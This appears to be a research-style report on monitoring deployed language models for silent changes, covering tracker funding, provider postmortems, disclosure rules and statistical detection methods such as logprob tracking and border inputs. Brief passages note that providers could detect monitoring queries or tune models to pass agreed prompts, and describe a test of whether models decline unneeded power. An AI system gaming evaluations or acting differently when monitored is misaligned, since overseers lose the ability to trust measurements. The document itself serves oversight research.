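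University projects have more money, but their funding usually has an end date. The French national research agency funded Chauvin and colleagues, and a public supercomputer centre provided computing and storage. At the prices above, their hourly tests would have cost only about $26 a year, so almost all the support must have gone to other things, such as salaries and the experiments that validated the method. If a project like this ends, the reason is more likely to be that nobody has time to maintain the tests than that they cost too much.

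HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a collection of benchmarks and public leaderboards from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. It entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. Volunteers now maintain it when they can, and they will add no new evaluations to the leaderboards. The policy gives no reason for the change, but it mentions a lack of "bandwidth" for supporting research collaborations.

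HELM mainly compared models with each other and was not built to retest one deployed model every week. Its slowdown still matters for monitoring because other projects use its software. DailyBench, for example, ran a version of a HELM benchmark. HELM's maintainers warn that tests may break when providers change their APIs or retire models, and a group that depends on the software may now have to fix them itself.

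The old results remain useful after new waves stop. Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind HELM, publishes every request and response on its leaderboards, so researchers can score the old answers in new ways. HELM's licence also allows anyone to copy the code and continue the work.

Other trackers depend on an organisation's continued interest. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark database and has said it intends to keep maintaining and expanding it. Commercial trackers can pay for their tests by selling the results. LLM Switchboard, a vendor's guide, reports that the tracker Artificial Analysis gives away its headline scores but charges for raw measurements and data over time. Researchers may therefore be unable to afford or republish a record that exists.

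### NewsGuard's move from monthly to quarterly tests

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, began testing leading chatbots every month in July 2024. Each time, it chose ten false claims spreading online and put each one to every chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Its analysts judged whether each answer debunked the claim, repeated it or avoided the question.

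On September 4, 2025, NewsGuard (2025) still described the test as monthly. On February 25, 2026, it published its January results as the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), so it must have changed the schedule between those dates. The next edition covered May, four months later, and came out on June 8. NewsGuard gave no reason for the change in announcing either edition. Saving labour is one possible reason, since analysts have to judge 330 answers per edition. That comes to 3,960 answers a year for a monthly test, compared with 990 for one run every four months.

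The earlier monthly results were already hard to compare:

| Month tested | Chatbots | Repeated a false claim | Gave no real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10 | 18% | 31% |
| December 2024 | 10 | 40% | 22% |
| April 2025 | 11 | 28% | 13% |
| June 2025 | 11 | 28% | 12% |
| July 2025 | 11 | 20% | 5% |
| August 2025 | 10 | 35% | 0% |

The false claims were different every time. In June 2025 they were about the Israel–Iran war, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers, a US budget bill and Moldova's coming elections, according to Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025). When the rate fell in July, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggested that a quieter month for news might explain it. Each claim accounts for a tenth of all the answers, so replacing a claim that no chatbot repeats with one that every chatbot repeats would raise the rate by ten percentage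 points, even if the chatbots hadn't changed.

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading because chatbots begin to cite debunkings once these appear online. The results therefore show how chatbots handled that month's falsehoods, which a fixed list of old claims could not. But a rise from one edition to the next may come from changes in the news, the chatbots or both. Comparing chatbots within one edition is more reliable because they all face the same claims.

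The list of chatbots changed less. The August 2025 edition covered ten, and the two quarterly editions covered the same ten products plus DeepSeek. Leaving out one chatbot can't explain the rise from 20% in July to 35% in August, because even if an eleventh had repeated no false claims in August, the rate would still have been about 32%. It is less clear which model versions NewsGuard tested. Its announcements name ChatGPT-5.2 in both January and May 2026, although Wang and colleagues were already testing GPT 5.4 in the ChatGPT app that spring. NewsGuard may have tested an older model in May or reused January's text.

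The headline measure also changed. NewsGuard's earlier "fail rate", which combined false answers with non-answers, fell from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. But NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) counted only false answers, which rose from 18% to 35%. Both changes occurred because chatbots had started searching the web and stopped avoiding questions about the news, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. Readers can tell that both kinds of answer increased only because NewsGuard also published the rate of non-answers.

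NewsGuard sells testing services to AI companies and licenses its database of false claims to them. Bad results could help it sell these services, but naming the worst chatbots could offend potential customers. It kept each chatbot's score anonymous for a year, "to encourage collaboration with the platforms", and then published the scores in September 2025. These interests don't mean its results are wrong, but they are a good reason to want the full prompts and answers. NewsGuard says it has given researchers recent claims and prompts on request.

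When the monitor began, NewsGuard planned to send its results every month to the European Commission and the US AI Safety Institute, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. Having government readers did not oblige NewsGuard to keep to a monthly schedule.

### What developers miss in their own systems

Developers can afford to test their models every hour and can see changes that outsiders can't, but they can still miss serious faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025.

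The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on August 29 to how the company spread traffic across its servers made this worse, and the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing.

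Two more faults appeared in late August. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug that sometimes produced completely wrong results. Engineers had accidentally hidden that bug in December 2024 with a temporary fix for another problem. They later removed the fix because they thought they had corrected the underlying cause.

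Users began to complain about Claude in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month. Complaints jumped on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first, but these tests did not pick up what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between hardware platforms.

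An outside series might not have done much better at first. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a test of 500 questions would have included about four misrouted requests. Even if the fault had spoiled half of those answers, the score would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points. A series run through Amazon's Bedrock service would have had even less to detect, because the routing fault never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there and the other two faults did not affect outside platforms at all. But outside researchers would have had an advantage over Anthropic's engineers, because they could have read all of their own prompts and answers without invading anyone's privacy.

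Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its customers, which should help it find similar faults sooner. Its list of changes does not include publishing the results, so the new tests may not give outsiders a record of how Claude behaves. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that providers do lower quality for these reasons, and outsiders would need their own frequent tests, or access to the company's, to find out.

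Businesses that build products on these models also have reason to test them. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that a business list what its product needs from a model, such as correctly formatted output, then test each update against that list and hold back any update that fails. In their trial of 25 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but one failure could easily be chance, because they also found that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

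Such tests can protect a business without creating a public record. The business chooses questions that matter to its own product, has little reason to publish the answers, and will probably stop testing a model when it switches to another. It also can't block an update that the provider applies without warning.

### What official rules require

In March 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) as AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists costs and organisational incentives among the obstacles to monitoring, and who should monitor and how often among the open questions. Practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. The document does not require anyone to monitor, but it mentions a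 separate White House memo with continuous monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

Four of the eight people who wrote it had left NIST by the time it appeared. They may have left for many different reasons, but a public body that wants to run a series for ten years has to plan for staff turnover by writing down its procedures.

The European Union goes further. According to Abraham and Bucknall, its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice expect developers of general-purpose models to document them, monitor them after release and report updates. These frameworks often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", but they don't clearly define either word. European Commission guidelines give a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A new system prompt or filter needs no training, so it could change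 a chatbot's answers without approaching the threshold.

The US state of Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Even if an auditor tested a deployed model directly, one test a year would miss most short episodes.

None of these rules requires a company to ask a deployed model the same questions on a fixed schedule and publish the answers. A company could meet its monitoring duties with private tests that it changes whenever it likes. Regulators might learn about serious problems this way, but a historian studying how a chatbot answered voters in a particular month would still depend on outside projects.

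### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the vague wording with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | Example | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model gains a dangerous ability, or its refusals on a fixed safety test change significantly | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move further than an agreed limit | Update the model's documentation |
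| Component | The company changes a system prompt, filter, search tool or routing rule | Record the change publicly within a set time |

The capability and drift triggers depend on measurement. A company can't know that refusals have changed unless it repeats the same test, so the proposal would in effect require regular testing. But Abraham and Bucknall don't specify how often. With quarterly tests, a model could drift beyond the limit for several weeks and return within it without setting off either trigger. The limit would also have to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs, or unchanged models would keep setting off the trigger. Abraham and Bucknall offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

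The component trigger would give researchers a dated list of changes to the components around a model, which they now lack. With that list, Dai and colleagues could have checked whether OpenAI changed a filter in the week that GPT-5 began refusing abortion pages. The trigger would work even when a test isn't sensitive enough to detect a change, because the company knows when it edits a system prompt.

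If the rule covered routine traffic changes, Anthropic would have logged the one on August 29, and outsiders could have compared its date with the rise in complaints. But the company didn't know about the original misrouting on August 5, so it could not have logged that. A log of every server adjustment might also be so long that nobody would notice the important entries.

Companies could also learn to do well on the agreed prompts while their models changed in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones. Secret prompts are better for a long series because the outsiders can keep them unchanged for years, whereas each change of prompts would prevent comparison with earlier results.

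Abraham and Bucknall expect companies to resist because the rules would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and make it harder to update models quickly. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules about disclosing and retesting changes. That shows such rules can work in industries that keep developing new technology. However, AI companies may update their systems far more often than a manufacturer changes an aircraft. The component trigger looks easiest to introduce, since companies presumably already record most of these changes internally.

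### Paying for a longer record

Metaxa and Engler say cost is the most immediate barrier to monitoring. They want AI companies to offer cheaper access for research, and foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure. They also want a future US administration to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and start a programme there that includes monitoring language models.

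Cheaper access would help soonest. A 50% discount would save about $58,000 a year on the full schedule for one model. But the company could withdraw the discount after an embarrassing result, and Metaxa and Engler themselves warn that social media companies gave researchers data only intermittently. A special research account would also make it easier for the company to treat monitors differently. A group could guard against this by sending 100 of its pages from an ordinary account in each wave, at a cost of about $7.

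Shared infrastructure would save more if several groups wanted the same answers. Ten universities that each ran the full schedule on one model would spend $1.16 million a year in total, while one shared series would cost a tenth of that. But a mistake in the shared software would affect every group, and a widely used tool can lose its active support, as HELM did. The shared project would need at least two institutions able to run it, and copies of all raw answers stored outside the institution in charge.

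Public funding is the most likely way to pay for a series that lasts decades. Federal agencies have long supported the household panels that Metaxa and Engler take as their model. Public money would also let a group continue through years when it found nothing new to publish. But the government might object to what the series showed about political topics, or fail to pass a budget.

The US consumer price index goes back to 1913, but it has no overall figure for October 2025. Congress had not approved funding, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices, and it could not collect October's prices after the government shutdown ended in November. A monitoring programme could protect itself from a similar funding lapse by setting money aside with a partner outside government. Three fortnightly waves on the full schedule, enough to cover six weeks, would cost about $13,300 per model.

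## How can a change be detected, even one that fell inside a gap?

A group that kept a model's answers from before a gap can compare them with new ones to test whether one unchanged system could have produced both sets. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. It starts by assuming that $P = Q$, where $P$ is the distribution of possible answers on the first date and $Q$ is the distribution on the second. The group then calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one it found.

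A permutation test does this by shuffling the answers. In the invented chart at the start, the chatbot refused 10 of 500 questions in week 4. Suppose it had refused 30 of 500 in week 8. The group mixes all 1,000 answers, splits them at random into two halves, counts the refusals in each half and repeats this thousands of times. The halves differ by 20 refusals or more in only about 0.2% of the splits. That share is the p-value, and one this small makes chance a poor explanation. The chart actually shows 11 refusals in week 8, which makes 21 across the two weeks. Because 21 can't be divided evenly, every split gives a difference of at least one, so the p-value is 100% and the group has no evidence of a change.

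The group can learn more from the same answers by shuffling within each question. Suppose the ten questions refused in week 4 were among the 30 refused in week 8. Then 20 questions changed, all from an answer to a refusal. If the group decided at random, for each question, whether to swap the two weeks' answers, all 20 changes would go in the same direction only about twice in a million tries.

A group can run the same kind of test on scores, whole texts or the probabilities behind a single word. This choice affects the cost of the test and the changes it can detect.

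### Benchmarks and whole answers

The most familiar method is to repeat a benchmark and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. The result is easy to interpret because the benchmark tests something the model is supposed to do well. But a benchmark marks each answer only as right or wrong, so it can miss changes that don't affect correctness. It also needs many questions, and DailyBench ended after 40 days because of their cost.

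Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the texts themselves. In their main set-up, they give a model 25 snippets of Wikipedia to continue and collect about ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long, at a temperature of 1. They then count the positions at which any two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the system hasn't changed, two answers from different dates should match about as often as two from the same date.

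Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of matching positions in answers $y$ and $y'$. The distance between the two dates, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y_1')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_2,y_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1,y_2)]$$

where $y_1$ and $y_1'$ are answers from the first date, $y_2$ and $y_2'$ are answers from the second, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. If answers from the same date match at 12 positions on average and answers from different dates match at nine, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. (The researchers also rescale the counts.) Shuffling the answers between the dates then gives a p-value.

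In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been compressed or given a hidden watermark. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

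*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found the test less effective. Against compressed versions of smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate false alarms alone would produce. The same model could also fail the test when run on different serving software. The test's performance seems to depend heavily on the model and the kind of change, so a group should try it on known changes before relying on it.

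### Logprob tracking, step by step

Some APIs return logprobs, the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities, along with the answer. A token with a probability of 50% has a logprob of about −0.7, and one with a probability of 5% has about −3.0. A single reply can contain up to 20 of these numbers, which provide far more information than the one token the model outputs.

The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers vary at temperature zero. Chauvin and colleagues therefore compare averages. Their prompt is the single letter "x", and they request one token of output with its logprobs. They send this request several times on each date. If a token appears in some replies but not in another, they fill in the lowest logprob that the other reply does contain, since the true value can't be higher. They then average the logprobs of each token separately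 for each date. Three tokens might give these invented results:

| Token | Average logprob before | Average logprob after | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| The | −1.6 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| I | −3.0 | −3.9 | 0.9 |

The test statistic $S$ is the average of the last column, here 0.5. For $n$ tokens with averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ on the two dates, it is

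$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Whether 0.5 is large depends on how much the endpoint normally varies. To find out, the researchers mix the replies from both dates, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and recalculate $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of splits in which $S$ is at least 0.5.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained some on between one and 512 extra examples, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They rated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a comparison involving a changed model than to one involving two samples of the same model. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

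| Method | What it compares | AUC | Hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | Right or wrong answers | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Texts of up to 50 tokens | 0.670 | $146 |

Logprob tracking's small lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 against 0.802 to 0.944), but the difference in cost is not in doubt. Logprob tracking was also better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra test required the removal of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required half. All three methods were less effective at detecting LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less.

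The main drawback is that most endpoints do not return logprobs. Of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, 164 (23%) returned them, including those for xAI's models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

### Border inputs

For the other endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability.

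The softmax formula from the first section shows why such prompts are useful. If two tokens have equal scores, the software picks each one half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update then raises one score by 0.05, the software picks that token 51% of the time at a temperature of 1, which nobody would notice, but 99% of the time at a temperature of 0.01. If one token had been well ahead before the update, a small change would not be visible at low temperature, because the software would still pick the same token every time.

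Rounding makes exact ties fairly common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the researchers send a model many one-token prompts, three times each at temperature zero, and keep the prompts that produce more than one first token. They choose five of these and sample each 50 times as a reference. Each later check takes three requests per prompt. For each prompt, they compare the token frequencies in the check with those in the reference using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares. If a model once split evenly between two tokens and now always picks one of them, the distance is 0.5.

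On altered versions of nine open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67 a year. Logprob tracking was slightly better where available.

Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on up to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, though a few of these also charged for reasoning tokens on every request. A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for another, so a group has to search again after a replacement. It can't search for the old model's border inputs once that model is gone.

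The researchers also checked 53 endpoints every day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A change counted as lasting only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of the eight, the replacement of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 described earlier. Two others affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had announced a replacement for that model on January 23, and the researchers suspect that the other two hosts made a similar swap.

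### How often do deployed models change?

The largest published count comes from the logprob study. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 of their 189 endpoints. Their hourly tracking added up to 42.8 endpoint-years (one endpoint followed for one year is one endpoint-year), so the average was 0.86 changes a year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of a model, so the number of separate events is probably 35. The results differ greatly between providers:

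| Provider | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI and Azure | 4.4 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Seven companies serving open-weight models | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

All 34 changes in the last row affected open-weight models. The number is high partly because these companies account for about three-quarters of the tracking time, but their rate of change was also higher. An open-weight model's published weights stay the same, so the hosts must have changed something else, such as the serving software, the number format or which model they served under that name.

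Nobody outside the companies knows which of the 37 detected changes were real. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The study therefore can't show how many of its detections were false or how many changes it missed.

The live monitoring probably missed some changes because the researchers deliberately set a high threshold. Each hour, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them, and they flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token on the list rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The live monitoring was therefore much less sensitive than the laboratory test, and it was also poor at detecting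 short changes. A change that lasted six hours would affect only a quarter of a 24-reply window, so it would have to alter probabilities by a factor of about 55 to bring $S$ to 1.0.

OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, but their underlying rate of change may not be zero. If each endpoint changed at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance of seeing no change in that time would be $e^{-6.9\lambda}$. That chance falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is 0.43, so the data still allow up to about 0.43 changes a year at 95% confidence. OpenAI's endpoints still look steadier than average, because at the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, the chance of seeing none would be only 0.3%.

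OpenAI also makes changes that the test may not detect. Its older API returns a code meant to identify the set-up that handled each request. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports 69,600 of these codes, collected between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had 129, although the logprob study had found no change in it between June and December 2025. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the codes mean, and many may stand for servers that give nearly identical answers. The codes show that a fixed model name covers many set-ups, but not that the model's behaviour changed.

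Detected changes are rarely confirmed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a stored baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Stability Monitor also flagged nearly every measurement of the Kimi-K2 model at DeepInfra in November 2025, but none at Moonshot, the model's developer. The flags at DeepInfra may be due more to constant variation in the endpoint than to a series of updates.

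### Testing across a gap

A group can run these tests across a gap only if it saved the right data beforehand. It can compare refusal rates if it saved refusal counts, and it can use Model Equality Testing if it saved several full answers per prompt. Logprob tracking requires saved logprobs. To use border inputs, the group must have searched for them before the gap began.

A small set of reference answers collected before a gap can help detect a change afterwards. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use five prompts that ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies work as a fingerprint. A check takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents with a stored fingerprint. Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers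 who secretly substitute a cheaper model, and it detected substitutions at a high rate across 240 pairs of models. A monitoring group could use the same test to compare one endpoint on two dates. An unchanged model can also fail the test because of a new system prompt or sampling setting. This makes it harder to identify the model, but a group monitoring the whole deployed system may want to detect those changes too.

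A difference between the answers before and after a gap shows only the net change, not when it happened, what caused it or how many steps it took. If the provider made a change and reversed it before the gap ended, the answers on both sides come from the same distribution, so no two-sample test can detect the change, however many answers the group collects.

The measured rates at least give an idea of the risk. If changes occur independently of each other at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per year, they follow a Poisson process, and the probability that a gap of $t$ years contains at least one is

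$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

| Assumed rate | Three-week gap | Three-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 a year (upper limit for OpenAI) | 2% | 10% |
| 0.86 a year (average of all endpoints) | 5% | 19% |
| 2.2 a year (Fireworks, the highest rate) | 12% | 42% |

At the average rate, a three-month gap has about a 19% chance of containing at least one change and a 2% chance of containing two or more. So if the group finds a net change, a single change is the more likely explanation.

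The Poisson assumption is only rough. Nebius's endpoint for Hermes-4-405B had three suspected changes between August and October 2025, while 160 of the 189 endpoints had none. The 19% figure is probably too high for most endpoints, and it is much too low for a few. A group with its own long record would do better to use its own rate. These figures also leave out changes too small or too brief for the flagging rule. The rule might have missed GPT-5's rise in abortion refusals, which lasted about a week, so the chance that such an episode fell inside a gap is unknown.

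### When does a detected change matter?

A very sensitive test will find changes that no user would notice. At the hosting company Chutes, the logprob study flagged a change in the listed tokens but not in their probabilities. The researchers think it was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Moving a model to new hardware, as Parasail did, can change a test's results without making the answers better or worse.

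Gao and colleagues checked how well their measure of the distance between two endpoints' answers matched the difference in the endpoints' scores on programming problems. The correlation was moderate, with the distance accounting for about 39% of the variation in the score differences ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had similar accuracy, often because both were usually wrong in different ways.

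A sensitive test can also miss important changes. If OpenAI adjusted a filter that applies only to questions about abortion, the model's reply to the letter "x" would probably stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues argue that most realistic changes affect the first token, though they accept that a change in the length of answers might not. Their argument is convincing for changes to a model's weights, which tend to affect all its answers, but less convincing for filters aimed at one topic. A provider could also recognise monitoring queries and treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

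One way to avoid trivial alarms is to measure the behaviour that matters and decide in advance how much change to tolerate. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) does this with a test that works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the current model's scores, such as toxicity scores, differ from the old model's by more than the tolerated amount. Each new batch of answers multiplies the wealth by a factor. If the true difference is within the tolerance, this factor averages at most 1, so the gambler can't expect to get richer. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If the change is within the tolerance, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, no matter how often the group checks.

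Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and tested models that they had deliberately made more toxic. The test caught almost 80% of even the mildest cases within 2,000 answers and raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. A tolerance above zero makes the alarm more meaningful, but someone has to choose it, and a regulator might accept less change than a developer would.

### Measuring how large a change could be

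A test that finds no change may have missed one. Kaplan, whose October 2026 criticism of drift studies is discussed earlier, built a test that reports how small a change it can detect. It measures a model's stable tendencies, which Kaplan calls its disposition, such as whether the model turns down power or resources that its task does not require. The main tests use 30 questions per tendency, each in six wordings, and another model sorts the answers into categories.

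Kaplan first took two samples from each of 40 versions of two small open models. On the questions about power and resources, the two samples differed by 0.6 percentage points on average. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Kaplan then trained the models on medical advice in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful, to check whether the test could detect changes of known strength.

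The smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the test's standard error. For the 30-question sets, this ranged from about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on how much a model's answers varied. More questions would have lowered it, but a better grading model would have helped little, because most of the noise came from the models being tested.

When Kaplan found no change, the result included a limit on how large a hidden change could be. The same calculation is useful for a gap. In the invented chart, the refusal rate was 2.0% before the gap and 2.2% after it. The group can report more than "no significant change". If it treats the answers as independent, it can say that the net change was probably no more than 1.7 points in either direction, and that a test of this size would reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the rate reached about 5.3%.

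Such a limit applies only to the settings tested. One version of Qwen3.5-9B was trained on data in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it scored within 3 points of a version trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. A series that always uses the default setting could miss a change like this, and a provider that shortened the model's reasoning to save money might expose it.

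An overall average can hide a change too. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful training barely moved the average over seven tendencies, but the score for turning down power and resources fell by about 18 points. Kaplan did not test closed models or provider updates, so the detection limits for a commercial endpoint may be quite different. A group can estimate its own detection limits by testing an endpoint twice on the same day.

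### Cheap checks that trigger fuller tests

Logprob tracking can run every hour, but it can't show what changed. A full set of questions can, but it costs too much to run that often. Chauvin and colleagues suggest combining them, so that an alarm from logprob tracking leads to a more thorough test.

One pass over AI Watchman's 3,121 pages costs $222, as calculated earlier. A group could run one full wave every quarter and another after each alarm. At 0.86 alarms a year, that is about 4.9 passes and $1,080 a year, compared with $5,800 for a pass every fortnight. The group could attempt every page five times in each wave and still spend a little less than it would on fortnightly passes.

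The hourly check also makes an old baseline more useful. Suppose an alarm comes ten weeks after the last full wave, and there were no alarms in between. The group then has some reason to think the wave still describes the model as it was just before the change. It can compare the new answers with the old ones and use the alarm to date any difference.

Cheap checks can also cover a gap in the fuller series. If they would notice an assumed 90% of the changes that matter, and they ran throughout a three-month gap without an alarm, the chance that the gap hides such a change would fall from 19% to about 2%. They should run on a different machine and account from the main series, because otherwise one failure could stop both. Checks run by another group would work just as well. Chauvin writes that the team is still monitoring many endpoints and is preparing a website with live results.

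The alarm needs a strict threshold because testing an unchanged endpoint every hour, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, would produce about 438 false alarms a year. Chauvin and colleagues avoid this with their rule of 12 standard deviations. Leshin and colleagues instead add up evidence over successive measurements until it passes a threshold. In their trials, they detected most changes at the next hourly measurement, but a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 measurements to detect.

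A full AI Watchman round is too slow to catch a short episode, so after an alarm the group could first send a small set of borderline pages, 20 times each, and then run the full round. Chishti and colleagues found that tests aimed at particular risks can reveal faults that overall scores miss, so this first set should cover the behaviour the group cares about most.

The group should still run some full waves without waiting for an alarm, because a change that affects only one topic may not trigger one. But quarterly waves would usually miss a seven-day rise in abortion refusals that did not alter the reply to "x", so the group could also test the ten abortion pages every week. At the same prices, that would cost about $37 a year.

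## How are missing results found and handled?

A log of answers cannot show every missing result, because a request that the software never sent leaves no entry. A monitoring group therefore needs a list of planned results, written before each wave, with one row for every combination of date, model, prompt and repeat. For AI Watchman's four chat series (GPT-4.1, GPT-5, and DeepSeek in English and Chinese), 26 waves of 3,121 pages come to 324,584 rows a year, which fits in a small database.

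After each wave, the group compares the list with what arrived and gives every row a status:

| What happened | Example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | The model repeats the page | Score it |
| Refusal in words | "I can't repeat" | Count as a refusal |
| Refusal by error | A filter blocks the prompt | Count as a refusal, with its own label |
| Technical failure | A rate limit or a timeout | Missing |
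| Never sent | The server was down | Missing |
| Invalid answer | Text cut off, or another model answered | Missing from this series, but keep the text |

Invalid answers are the easiest to overlook, because every row still has a file. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) describes a study designed to collect 1,400 answers by asking five models 70 questions in four combinations of English and Norwegian. Content filters blocked 26 answers, all to Norwegian prompts. The software had not recorded why each answer stopped, so to find answers that had been cut off, the researchers later searched for those that ended without punctuation. They found 110. About 70% of these were in Norwegian, probably because models split Norwegian into more tokens and so reached the 1,000-token limit sooner. The count is only an estimate, because a complete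 answer can also end without punctuation, for example if it finishes with a list.

The researchers then dropped any question that a model had refused in any language combination, which left 1,348 answers. This kept the comparison fair, because each model had the same questions in every combination. But it also removed the questions on which the filters had treated the two languages differently.

### When an error is an answer

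DeepSeek and GPT-5 return some refusals as error code 400, which normally means the customer sent a faulty request. A programming mistake can produce the same code, but refusals can be identified by the error message. DeepSeek's message for a refusal is "Content Exists Risk", and GPT-5's includes the words "limited access to this content for safety reasons".

Suppose that a group sends 1,000 prompts. The model answers 950 and refuses 30 in words, and a filter blocks the other 20 with an error:

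| Treatment of the 20 errors | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 30 / 980 | 3.1% |
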